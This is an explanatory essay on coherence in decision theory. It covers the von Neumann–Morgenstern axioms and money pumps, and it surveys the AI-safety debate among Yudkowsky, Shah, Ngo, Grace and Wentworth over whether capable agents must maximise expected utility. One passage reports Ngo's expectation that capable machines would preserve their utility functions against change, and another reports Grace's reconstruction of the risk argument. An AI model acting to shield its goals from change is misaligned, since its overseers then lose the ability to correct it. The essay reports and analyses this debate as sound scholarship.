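# Coherence in real-world agents: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the Bayesian treatment compared

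## What it means to call an agent coherent

Decision theory studies choice, especially when outcomes are uncertain. Its central standard is maximising expected utility. To do this, an agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it wants that outcome, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. An agent is coherent if its preferences meet a short list of conditions, and several twentieth-century theorems show that such an agent chooses exactly as if it were maximising expected utility.

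The theorems are about preferences, but people who study a rat, a company or a piece of software can't observe its preferences directly. They have a record of what it did, and sometimes they can examine its mechanism, such as its neurons, board minutes or source code. To judge from this evidence whether the agent is coherent, they have to decide what counts as a possible outcome, what the agent believed about the odds, and which of its movements were choices. It is an open question whether "coherent" has a definite meaning for a physical agent once these decisions are made explicit, or whether the verdict mostly reflects how they were made.

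### Preferences, utilities and a lost penny

In these theorems, a preference is a comparison in which the agent would rather have one thing than another. The simplest things to compare are outcomes, the mutually exclusive results a choice may have. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. None of these preferences is wrong on its own, but the three are inconsistent together.

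Suppose the diner is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza. He prefers pineapple, so he pays a penny to switch to it. Before the slice arrives, someone offers him onion instead, free of charge, and he accepts. He then accepts another free swap, from onion to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less.

A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave him with a loss. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some available alternative in a respect he cares about and better in none. Here the alternative was to make no trades. The example works only if the diner wants the penny, or whatever it stands for (Yudkowsky suggests the time spent shuffling slices), and likes pineapple enough to pay for it. He must also take each offer as it comes, without looking ahead to where the offers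 lead.

There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and a diner who sticks to any of them is safe from this pump, so the story doesn't show which topping is best. Each ranking can also be represented by a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred outcome always gets the higher number. A diner who ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom last could have the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 0. A diner with circular preferences can't have a utility function, because onion's number would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's.

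So far the numbers carry only an order. Uncertainty requires more of them, because the agent now has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU(\text{option}) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

In Yudkowsky's example, an agent that values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple can trade one apple for a coin flip that yields an orange on heads and three plums on tails. Measured in apples, the flip is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, while keeping the apple is worth 1. The agent could accept without any opinion about the coin's odds, because both outcomes are worth more than one apple.

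If tails yields one plum instead of three, an agent that flips tails ends up worse off than if it had kept its apple. The flip is then worth taking only if the agent gives heads a probability above one third. If the agent turns the flip down, an observer cannot tell from that one refusal whether it thinks heads unlikely or cares less for oranges than the observer supposed.

Utilities also have no fixed scale. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, leaves the agent's choices unchanged. The agent doesn't need to have these numbers in mind, either. In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as his budget allows. He accepts every proposal that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every one above $600,000, and no proposal falls in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 per life as well as they fit $590,000, though he may never have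 thought of a price and may find the idea repellent. The utility function is a description of his choices, and more than one function can fit them.

### What a representation theorem does

A representation theorem proves that such a description exists if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, called axioms, one of which rules out circles like the diner's. The description is a utility function that ranks the agent's options, by expected utility, in the same order as the agent does. The best known of these theorems, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences among lotteries, which assign known probabilities to outcomes. Leonard Savage's theorem does not assume known probabilities but derives them from the agent's choices. With either theorem, a few numbers can summarize many preferences. An agent may face infinitely many comparisons between gambles over a dozen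 outcomes, but if the axioms hold, a dozen utilities and the probabilities are enough to reproduce the agent's preference in every one.

These theorems don't specify what an agent should want, nor do they show that violating the axioms leaves the agent worse off. Showing that takes a separate argument, such as a money pump, with its own assumptions. In the debate about AI, people often use "coherence theorem" for a result that would show that any agent who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to dominated strategies. Whether any such theorem exists is disputed. Yudkowsky, who did much to spread the phrase, described his own examples only as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" in a footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. For the actual mathematics, he referred readers chiefly to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

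### Ought to be, will be, is

"Rational agents are coherent" can mean that agents ought to be coherent, that capable agents will turn out to be coherent, or that a particular system is coherent now. Writers often switch between these claims without saying so, although quite different evidence is relevant to each.

The money pump bears most directly on whether an agent ought to be coherent, because the diner does badly by the standard of what he himself wants. One can accept this and still expect people to behave incoherently, as they do. Experimenters can easily elicit inconsistent preferences from human subjects, especially when they hide the inconsistency among other questions.

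To predict that an agent will become coherent, one needs to know what would make it so. Either the agent must notice its incoherence, consider it worth fixing and be able to change its own preferences, or someone with power over the agent must fix it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests that an agent that lost money by trading in a circle might decide the loss was good, since each trade was good. The page concludes that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI must be coherent. They suggest some pressure toward coherence, of unknown strength, and only on things with preferences that their own choices could thwart.

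An observer may be unable to tell from a system's behavior whether it is coherent. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates this with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting quietly in the driveway. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other's outing go ahead. The cars look the same from outside, but Grace expects the second to drive off eventually, once the couple resolves their disagreement.

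Grace concludes that coherence belongs to behaviour taken together with the preferences and beliefs that actually produce it, so a system can look coherent without being so. This gives the word a definite meaning if the system has preferences inside it. The couples clearly do, but it is much less clear that a single animal or program does, as Grace acknowledges when she notes that people often define preferences by behaviour. On that definition there may be no difference between looking coherent and being coherent, and critics have argued that any behaviour would then count as coherent.

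### Yudkowsky's argument about optimised agents

The argument that brought these questions into the study of AI is a prediction, made in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. The entry starts from the link between incoherence and loss. In its version of the pizza story, a traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. He pays $50 for a taxi to each city in turn and ends up back in Berkeley with $150 less. This is clearly a loss as long as he values money consistently, even though his preferences among cities are inconsistent.

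Whatever process produces a highly capable agent will tend to remove this kind of behaviour. The agent may notice the waste and revise itself, or its programmers may notice and revise it. A training method that rewards success will reinforce the less wasteful route, and so will natural selection. None of these processes requires knowledge of decision theory or a concept of irrationality, only that particular circular trips show up as losses. According to the argument, once the visible losses are gone, the agent will look coherent to us.

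Yudkowsky qualifies this conclusion in several important ways. Perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent has. For example, an agent may give a modest probability that a theorem A is true, then give a higher probability that both A and a lemma B are true, because the mention of B has shown it how a proof of A might go. Yet A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. He therefore restricts the claim to violations that humans could specifically predict. If a violation is simple enough for us to predict, the agent has enough computation to find and remove it, and if it is large enough for us to care about, it does enough damage to be worth removing. Similarly, a chess grandmaster makes mistakes, but a beginner watching the game cannot predict which ones.

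The optimisation must also be both strong and general. A process strong enough to produce a very capable agent might still fail to remove one particular kind of incoherence, provided the agent itself also tolerated it. Harmless inconsistencies could survive too, since nobody gains by spending effort on removing them. Yudkowsky also describes a powerful agent that the argument would not cover, made by running a fixed set of known algorithms on an enormous amount of computing power and preventing the result from modifying itself or building other agents. He expects at least some mind designs to escape the argument, and he leaves open the possibility that there is something better than expected utility that humans have not yet found.

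With these hedges, the claim is as much about the people making predictions as about the machine. They should not describe a future AI as visibly incoherent in specific ways. Going from "we cannot name its violations" to "we should reason about it as if it had none" requires a further assumption, which Arbital acknowledges might fail. The entry also warns developers against making a safety plan depend on coherence.

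Even so, the conclusion attracted attention because of what people hoped to infer from it. Nobody in 2017 could examine an AI far more capable than a human, but if competence alone made an agent coherent, people could say something about such an AI before anyone built it. Grace reconstructs an argument that goes further: coherent agents pursue goals, meaning that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely; very intelligent agents that pursue goals are good at achieving them; and where their goals differ from ours, we are in danger. Drawing such a large conclusion from a few axioms about preference was bound to attract criticism, and most of the later debate over the word "coherent" is about whether the conclusion follows.

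The debate began in 2007, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would remove weaknesses that waste its resources and so come to maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gave the idea its best-known form. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence alone does not show that an agent has goals. Richard Ngo joined the debate in February 2019, asking what coherence could mean for behaviour that unfolds over time, given that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns hypothetical choices at a single moment. Between 2019 and 2021 John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that the debate had focused on the wrong theorem, because the results that matter derive an agent's probabilities instead of assuming them and measure failure by wasted resources. In 2023 the philosopher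 Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people had cited and argued that none of them shows what the term "coherence theorem" implies.

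## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem: utility from lotteries with given probabilities

Ngo and Wentworth both objected to how people were using the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem. The theorem came out of von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on a mathematical theory of games and markets in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which had little to do with judging whether agents are coherent. They needed numbers for how much the players wanted each result. The theorem gives conditions under which such numbers exist for an agent that already knows the probability of each result under every option.

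### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

The theorem starts from a set of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Suppose the agent will get nothing, $40 or $100. A lottery assigns each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A 50% chance of $40 and otherwise nothing is a lottery, and so is $40 for certain. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* writes a lottery as a list of numbers, p = (p(x₁), p(x₂), …, p(xₙ)), where p(x₁) is the probability of outcome x₁. Only these probabilities matter, so a lottery that pays $100 on the spin of a roulette wheel is the same as one that pays $100 on the draw of a card, if the chances are equal.

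Lotteries can also come in stages. If a coin toss decides whether the agent gets a ticket that pays $100 half the time, the agent has a 25% chance of $100. The theorem treats this as identical to a single draw with a 25% chance of $100.

The remaining ingredient is the agent's preferences, which must cover every pair of lotteries. This is a demanding requirement, because even three outcomes yield infinitely many lotteries, most of which the agent will never be offered. L ≻ M means that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M, and L ~ M means that it is indifferent between them.

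### The four axioms

Modern presentations of the theorem usually have four axioms. One of them, completeness, requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the agent is indifferent, any small improvement to one lottery will make the agent prefer it. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may have no preference, and still have none after the law firm adds a thousand dollars to its offer. That person isn't indifferent, so his preferences are incomplete.

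Transitivity requires that if L ≻ M and M ≻ N, then L ≻ N, and likewise for indifference. The diner who ranked three pizza toppings in a circle violates it.

The other two axioms concern mixtures. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Continuity requires that if L ≻ M ≻ N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and another is worse, with L and N both having positive probability in each mixture. This means no outcome can be so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. If N is death, L is $100 and M is $40, the agent must accept some tiny risk of death to get $100 instead of $40. Anyone who drives across town to collect $100 when $40 is waiting at home has accepted such a risk.

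Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers:

$$L \succ M \iff pL + (1-p)N \succ pM + (1-p)N \quad \text{for every } N \text{ and every } 0 < p < 1$$

Suppose an agent prefers $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. Now suppose it gets whichever of the two it chose only if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. The independence axiom requires it to still choose the $40, so it must prefer a 50% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $100.

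The usual argument for the independence axiom is that an agent receives only one prize from a lottery, so the other prizes should not affect how much that one is worth. In a bundle of goods, by contrast, one item can affect the value of another, as when a left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one. Many people reject this reasoning in certain choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, and theorists disagree about whether such people are incoherent.

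Independence, the condition that critics of expected utility attack most often, is not among the axioms listed in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) traces how it came in through the notation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied their mixing operation to what they called utilities, which Fishburn and Wakker read as classes of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent. Mixing classes makes sense only if swapping a lottery for an equally good one leaves the value of the mixture unchanged, which is a form of independence.

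The omission confused readers for years. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. In 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained where the axiom was implicit in the original theory. Norman Dalkey had given the same explanation in 1949, but few people noticed it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their operation to the adding of masses in physics. If two stones have the same mass, either adds the same amount to a loaded scale. Fishburn and Wakker accept the comparison but point out that physicists established this about masses by experiment, while experiments on choice under risk have found violations of independence.

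### Building the utility function

If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent whose preferences fit such a function satisfies the axioms. The axioms are therefore an exact test of whether an agent's preferences are coherent when the odds are known.

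The proof constructs a utility function. The best outcome, $100, has a utility of 1, and the worst, nothing, has a utility of 0. The utility of $40 is the probability at which the agent finds a lottery that pays $100 or nothing exactly as good as $40 for certain. The proof must show that exactly one such probability exists.

A higher chance of $100 is always better than a lower one. For example, we can line up a 70% chance and a 50% chance so that both lotteries pay $100 in the same 50% of cases and nothing in the same 30%. In the remaining 20%, only the first pays. The agent prefers $100 to nothing, so by independence it prefers the 70% chance.

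Now suppose the agent chooses between $40 and a chance p of $100, as p rises gradually from 0 to 1. At 0 the agent takes the $40, and at 1 it takes the $100. By completeness, it can compare the two options at every value in between. By transitivity, it never switches back to the $40, because once a gamble is at least as good as $40, every better gamble beats $40. So a cut-off must separate the chances that are too low from those that are high enough.

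Continuity guarantees that the agent is indifferent between the gamble and $40 at the cut-off. If the agent strictly preferred the gamble there, it would still prefer the gamble with a slightly lower chance of $100, so the true cut-off would be lower. If it strictly preferred the $40, it would still do so when the gamble had a slightly higher chance of $100, so the true cut-off would be higher. The agent must therefore be indifferent, and because a higher chance of $100 is always better, it is indifferent at only one value of p.

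Suppose this value is 60%. Then u($40) = 0.6. The agent is cautious about money, since it would rather have $40 for certain than a 59% chance of $100, which pays $59 on average. The theorem permits this because the axioms don't require the agent to rank lotteries by their average payout.

Once u($40) is known, one can work out how the agent must value other lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $40. The agent is indifferent between $40 and a 60% chance of $100, so by independence one can replace the $40 with that gamble. The result is a 50% chance of a 60% chance of $100, which is a 30% chance of $100. The agent must therefore be indifferent between a 50% chance of $40 and a 30% chance of $100. If it chose a 25% chance of $100 over a 50% chance of $40, it would violate at least one axiom.

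The same substitution works for any lottery. Consider one that pays $100 a quarter of the time, $40 half the time and nothing otherwise. Replacing the $40 with its equivalent gamble gives a total chance of $100 of

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.55$$

The agent must prefer $40 for certain, which has a utility of 0.6, even though the lottery pays $45 on average. The expected utility calculation here is the same as the ordinary calculation for combining probabilities in stages. It reduces each lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

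The theorem fixes the ratios between gaps in utility but leaves the zero and the unit open. Utilities of 20, 80 and 120 would therefore represent this agent's preferences as well as 0, 0.6 and 1 do. Utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 would not, because they would make the agent indifferent between $40 for certain and a 50% chance of $100. On any valid scale, the gap between nothing and $40 is one and a half times the gap between $40 and $100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to the history of temperature. When people could tell only which of two bodies was warmer, they could only rank temperatures. Thermometers gave temperature a scale on which the zero and the size of a degree were conventions. Because each person's utility scale has its own zero and unit, a utility of 0.6 for one person and 0.8 for another doesn't show that the second wants the thing more.

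The gaps between utilities don't necessarily measure strength of desire, though von Neumann and Morgenstern encourage that reading in their 1944 book. In their example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass with an even chance of containing tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, they suggest, his preference for coffee over milk is greater than his preference for tea over coffee. But he might also take it because he dislikes gambling. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their axioms had left out a pleasure or displeasure in taking chances. They replied that they had "practically defined" utility as the quantity for which taking expected values is legitimate, and that at this level of the theory one could not describe a separate utility of gambling without contradiction.

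Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that the rule for lotteries in stages came closest to ruling out any pleasure in gambling itself. Someone who enjoys suspense might prefer two draws to one, even when the overall chances are the same. The utility function summarizes an agent's preferences among lotteries. Fishburn and Wakker note that economists have long debated whether it also measures how intensely the agent wants things.

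### Why the odds come first

Most economists in 1944 held that utility numbers show only the order of a person's preferences. An order is enough to analyse how shoppers choose between baskets of goods, but it isn't enough to rank gambles by their average utility, because the ranking can change with the numbers chosen to represent the order. If the utilities of nothing, $40 and $100 are 0, 1 and 2, a coin flip between nothing and $100 has an average utility of 1, the same as $40. If they are 0, 9 and 10, the order is the same, but the flip has an average utility of 5, which is less than the 9 for $40.

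A theory of games needs such averages because in many games a player does best by choosing at random. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit a player who favours heads, so the safe way to play is to toss the coin. Tossing the coin gives the player a lottery whose outcomes are winning and losing, and to compare it with other ways of playing, the theory must assign values to lotteries.

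For most of the book, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that everyone wants money and that money and utility are the same thing. They described their attitude to utility as "mainly opportunistic". The theorem supported one part of this assumption by showing that numerical utility required little more than economists already accepted. If people can compare any two events, including events with known probabilities, and their preferences meet a few plausible conditions, then numbers can represent their utilities.

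The argument uses probability to measure utility. An agent's indifference at 60% shows that $40 has a utility of 0.6 only if the agent believes its chance of winning is 60%. If it suspects that the wheel is rigged in its favour and puts its chance at 80%, its indifference shows a utility of 0.8, and an experimenter who recorded 0.6 would be wrong. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that many people think of probability as a personal estimate, but they set this view aside because it "would not serve our purpose". They treated probability as a long-run frequency. A 60% chance then means that the wheel pays out on about 60 of every 100 spins over a long series, which anyone can check by counting the results.

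Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted in a footnote that readers who objected to interpreting probabilities as frequencies could axiomatise probability and preference together and still obtain a numerical utility. They promised to discuss this later. Savage published a theory of this kind in 1954. Wentworth is right that the VNM theorem assumes the agent's probabilities, but von Neumann and Morgenstern made this assumption for convenience. They did not argue in their book that real agents know the probabilities of their options' outcomes.

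Taking probabilities as given suited the situations von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind. They imagined Robinson Crusoe alone on his island, growing crops in uncertain weather whose probabilities he could determine statistically. If other people joined him, their choices would be uncertain too, but von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that he could treat those choices statistically, because the others would also be reasoning about him. The two meant the theory of games to handle such choices. They also assumed that everyone in the economy has complete information about the physical situation and can carry out any calculation that information allows.

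Much real uncertainty fits neither case. A company deciding whether to buy a rival can't look up how often this particular merger succeeds, and the merger's success isn't an opponent's move. Anyone applying the theorem to this decision has to supply the odds, and can do so only by deciding what the directors believed.

### What the theorem leaves out

Outside casinos, options rarely come with known probabilities. An agent might have to choose between $40 and a bet that pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. Suppose two agents both assign $40 a utility of 0.6, but one thinks the chance of rain is 80% and the other thinks it is 30%. The first should take the bet and the second should take the $40. Both can satisfy all four axioms, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either estimate. Even an agent with inconsistent estimates, such as 80% for rain and 50% for no rain, can satisfy the axioms, because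 they cover only preferences among lotteries with given probabilities, such as bets on a roulette wheel.

A refusal of the rain bet is therefore as ambiguous to an observer as a refusal of Yudkowsky's coin flip for fruit. The theorem avoids this ambiguity only by specifying the probabilities as part of each option.

The axioms don't mention trades, losses or opponents either. To show that an agent will lose something by violating one of them, one has to specify the offers it receives, their order, and how it responds. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can show this for the completeness axiom.

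Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a short list of axioms that would yield the result, each with an immediate meaning that readers could judge for themselves. They doubted completeness most. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for someone who can neither choose between two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. Whether people always can was, they said, a question of fact that deserved study, "both for individuals and for organizations". They thought a theory was still possible without the axiom, but utility would then be a set of several numbers instead of one, which they found more complicated and less satisfactory.

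Von Neumann and Morgenstern also left out time. They placed all the events they were comparing at one standard moment, preferably in the near future, to avoid weighing earlier benefits against later ones. So the axioms apply to the preferences an agent has at one time. Someone who prefers tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to tea on Tuesday violates none of them. The diner with the circular tastes violates transitivity if he has all three preferences at once, but his three swaps don't prove that he does, since his tastes may have changed between swaps.

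No record could contain all the preferences that the theorem requires. A lottery's outcomes exclude one another, so an agent that receives $100 will never receive the $0 or $40 that the same lottery might have paid. Most of the agent's preferences concern options it will never face. In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern accordingly write of "imagined events", and they expected to learn an agent's preferences between such events by asking.

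Some economists of the time thought that this made the whole subject empty, because "utility" and "preference" were only definitions with no observable consequences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that force, mass and charge also begin as definitions, and that scientists test such concepts through the theories they build with them. This is a reasonable defence if we can determine the preferences from something observable. For people, answers to a questionnaire about lotteries may be enough, but we have to infer a rat's preferences from what it does.

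## Reading preferences off behaviour: can anything observed be incoherent?

To infer a rat's preferences from what it does, an observer has to treat its movements as choices between options. If the rat turns left towards cheese when it could have turned right towards grain, the observer records a preference for cheese. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. With a long enough list of them, the observer could look for cycles and other violations of the axioms.

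But the two turns differed in more than food. The rat turned left at noon, having turned right the day before, so its choice could also reflect a liking for left turns or for variety. Choices that look inconsistent under one description of the options may look consistent under another. Shah went further in his 2018 reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that whatever an agent does, some utility function makes it the best thing the agent could have done.

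### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's construction starts with the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action after every possible history, where a history is everything that has happened up to that point. The utility function simply rewards the agent for following its own policy:

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

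A robot that lies on the ground and twitches scores 1 at every step under its own utility function, and no other action would score higher at any step. A program that always picks the option labelled "A" does equally well under its own function.

If an agent's behaviour can destroy it, the policy it follows may not maximise the sum of these points. Suppose the robot's policy is to twitch twice and then roll off a ledge, which earns 3 points, but to twitch ten more times if it fails to roll off at the third step. Staying on the ledge forfeits one point and earns ten, so the robot would do better by breaking its own policy. One fix is to award nothing after the first departure from the policy. Another is to score complete trajectories, giving 1 to those in which the agent follows its policy throughout and 0 to the rest. An observer who has only a record of behaviour can give the highest utility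 to exactly the trajectories in which that behaviour occurs.

This utility function ranks highest whatever Shah's robot does, which is different from a desire to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect itself from damage, because a broken robot can't twitch, but Shah's robot has no such reason. If its motor burns out at noon, we can write a function that ranks highest the trajectories in which that happens. We can do this only after learning what the robot did, so the function doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

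The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rules out many patterns of preference, including any pair of preferences among lotteries that violates independence, and Shah didn't claim otherwise. But if outcomes are complete trajectories and the observer has no access to the agent's probabilities, a record of behaviour contains no such pair. Only one trajectory happens, so the observer can rank it above all the others without creating a cycle.

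Shah concluded that we can't infer that a machine pursues goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function, since the robot's twitching also maximises one and isn't aimed at anything. AI Impacts accepts this as a point of logic. We can still have other reasons to expect machines with goals, such as people wanting to build them, but those are facts about people and don't follow from the theorem.

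### The circular trip

Shah's construction depends on treating a whole trajectory as one outcome. It might be easier to show that behaviour is incoherent if each outcome were only part of a trajectory. Richard Ngo examined this possibility in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using a version of Arbital's traveller, who pays $50 a leg to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco.

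Suppose that outcomes are world-states, meaning the condition of the world at one moment, and that each has a fixed value to the traveller. The value of being in a city then includes whatever he can best do from there, but it doesn't depend on how he arrived. Let V(F), V(J) and V(B) be the values, in dollars, of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. He could have stayed put each time, so each fare shows that the next city was worth at least $50 more to him than the one he was leaving:

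$$V(J)-V(F)\ge 50,\qquad V(B)-V(J)\ge 50,\qquad V(F)-V(B)\ge 50$$

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 150, so no set of values satisfies all three. If outcomes are world-states, the trip is incoherent.

If outcomes are trajectories, the contradiction disappears. The traveller may prefer a life that includes the round trip to one that doesn't. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She wanted to visit Paris and come back, so the airline hasn't pumped her for money.

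Yudkowsky used the circular trip as an example of incoherence, so Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky can't have meant preferences over trajectories. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, and no theorem requires an agent to care about world-states. Expecting advanced AI to care about them therefore requires a separate reason, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

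We also can't simply stipulate that sensible preferences are about world-states, because people care about other things. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. Nobody could tell from the state of the world at any single moment whether she had succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may have been lost or faked. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. Playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest wouldn't give the musician what he wants. People who think it matters whether they kept their promises, and not only how things turned out, also care about trajectories.

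A physicist might object that the laws of physics appear to be reversible, so the exact present state of the universe records its whole past, including who read the book. Ngo replies that predictions about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level features of physics. The objection would also undermine itself, because if every world-state contained a full record of its past, a preference among world-states could be a preference among histories, and the traveller could again claim to want the world-state that records his round trip.

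Even if we allow only preferences over world-states, the traveller, like the pizza diner, may have changed his tastes along the way, and no coherence theorem forbids this. People decide to become rock stars, suffer brain damage or give in to blackmail, and want different things afterwards. Ngo was willing to set this aside for very capable machines. He expected them to preserve their utility functions, because the better an agent is at getting what it now wants, the more it stands to lose if its wants change.

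In a revised version of the essay, Ngo added a problem about indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two options can reasonably take either, so an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes can reasonably do anything, including pay $150 to end up where it started. One could exclude agents that are indifferent too often, but that requires choosing a threshold. One could also assume that the traveller wants to keep his money, and some theorists base their tests of coherence on resources for this reason.

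The traveller's beliefs could also excuse his behaviour. The calculation with V assumed that he knew what he would find in each city. Suppose instead that he thought there was a 60% chance that a stranger in San Jose would hand him $1,000. The trip was then worth $600 to him on average, and the fare was $50. Nobody gave him anything, but he thought the same about Berkeley, and then about San Francisco. If he regarded the three chances as independent, his disappointment in San Jose gave him no reason to expect less of Berkeley. His beliefs were foolish, but he revised them correctly after each trip, and he always expected the next one to be worth more than the fare.

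An observer can't see such beliefs directly. As Ngo put it in the revised version, the most we can ask is whether some coherent set of preferences, together with some prior, would make every action the best one in the agent's own judgment. A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. For any finite record of actions, some prior will meet this condition, though it may be bizarre. We could require the prior to be reasonable, but people don't agree on what that means.

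Finally, when the traveller gets back to San Francisco, he is older and remembers San Jose and Berkeley. Strictly speaking, he has reached a new world-state, so his choices don't form a circle. We usually ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we think he has been inconsistent, even though the outcome he accepted includes the memory of having refused. But we can't always ignore memories. An explorer who walks into a swamp and back to camp has learned where the swamp is, and that may have been worth the walk.

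Ngo concluded that any useful claim about the coherence of real behaviour has to specify that outcomes differ only in ways that humans consider important. He argued that the theorems no longer support the claim once such conditions are added, because they don't cover what humans consider important. He recommended asking whether a system is goal-directed instead of using formal coherence to predict its behaviour. Shah also used the notion of goal-directedness and openly left it intuitive.

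Ngo later wrote in a note on the original version that he was no longer confident that his two definitions, one in terms of world-states and the other in terms of trajectories, were useful, though he stood by the essay's broad argument. Anyone who proposes a different definition will still have to decide which world-states count as the same and what the agent believed, so his doubt matters less than it may seem.

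Wentworth objected to the idea that any behaviour can be rationalised, because we often know what a system would have done in other circumstances. With software, an experimenter can easily find this out by running a saved copy of a program several times from the same starting point and offering it a different pair of options each time. The program has no memory of earlier runs. If it chooses onion over pineapple in one run, pineapple over mushroom in another and mushroom over onion in a third, a change in its tastes between runs can't explain the cycle.

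Shah agreed that maximising expected utility is a substantial claim when we have evidence of this kind. But he pointed out that this doesn't help the argument he was criticising, which tries to draw conclusions about a machine from its intelligence alone, before there is a machine to test. Shah's utility function also already covers what an agent would do after every history, so extra runs can't refute it. They show circular preferences only if onion offered against pineapple counts as the same outcome as onion offered against mushroom.

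### What counts as the same outcome

Economists and philosophers were arguing about this before it came up in the study of AI. A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake will take the small slice when offered a medium one and a small one. If the host adds a large slice, she will take the medium one. She has switched from preferring the small slice to preferring the medium one because of a slice she didn't take. This violates a standard condition on consistent choice, that removing an option she would not have chosen should leave her choice the same. But nobody who knows she is being polite would call her confused.

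In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen used examples like this to argue that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He still saw practical reasons to use consistency conditions, but thought any defence of them would have to draw on such outside facts.

Critics reply that the example leaves out what matters to the guest. If the options are described as "the largest slice on the plate" and "a slice that isn't the largest", her choices are consistent. Critics who argue this way can keep the condition, but they concede much of Sen's point, since we can't choose the right description until we know what she is trying to do.

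It is also unclear where such rescues should stop. In an example of the philosopher John Broome's, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to climbing mountains, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers climbing mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle. Maurice can break it by distinguishing between staying at home when the alternative was Rome and staying at home when the alternative was the mountains. Then he has four outcomes, which he can rank without contradiction:

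| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Staying at home after turning down Rome |
| 2 | Visiting Rome |
| 3 | Climbing mountains |
| 4 | Staying at home after turning down the mountains |

Maurice's distinction seems fair, because declining a dangerous trip can show cowardice in a way that declining a dull one doesn't. But the pizza diner could also say that onion when the alternative was pineapple is a different outcome from onion when the alternative was mushroom. If everyone may draw such distinctions whenever they like, no set of choices will violate transitivity. Philosophers call this kind of redescription reindividuation. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises attempts to save the axioms from counterexamples in this way, and cites Broome's warning that they can leave the axioms with no content.

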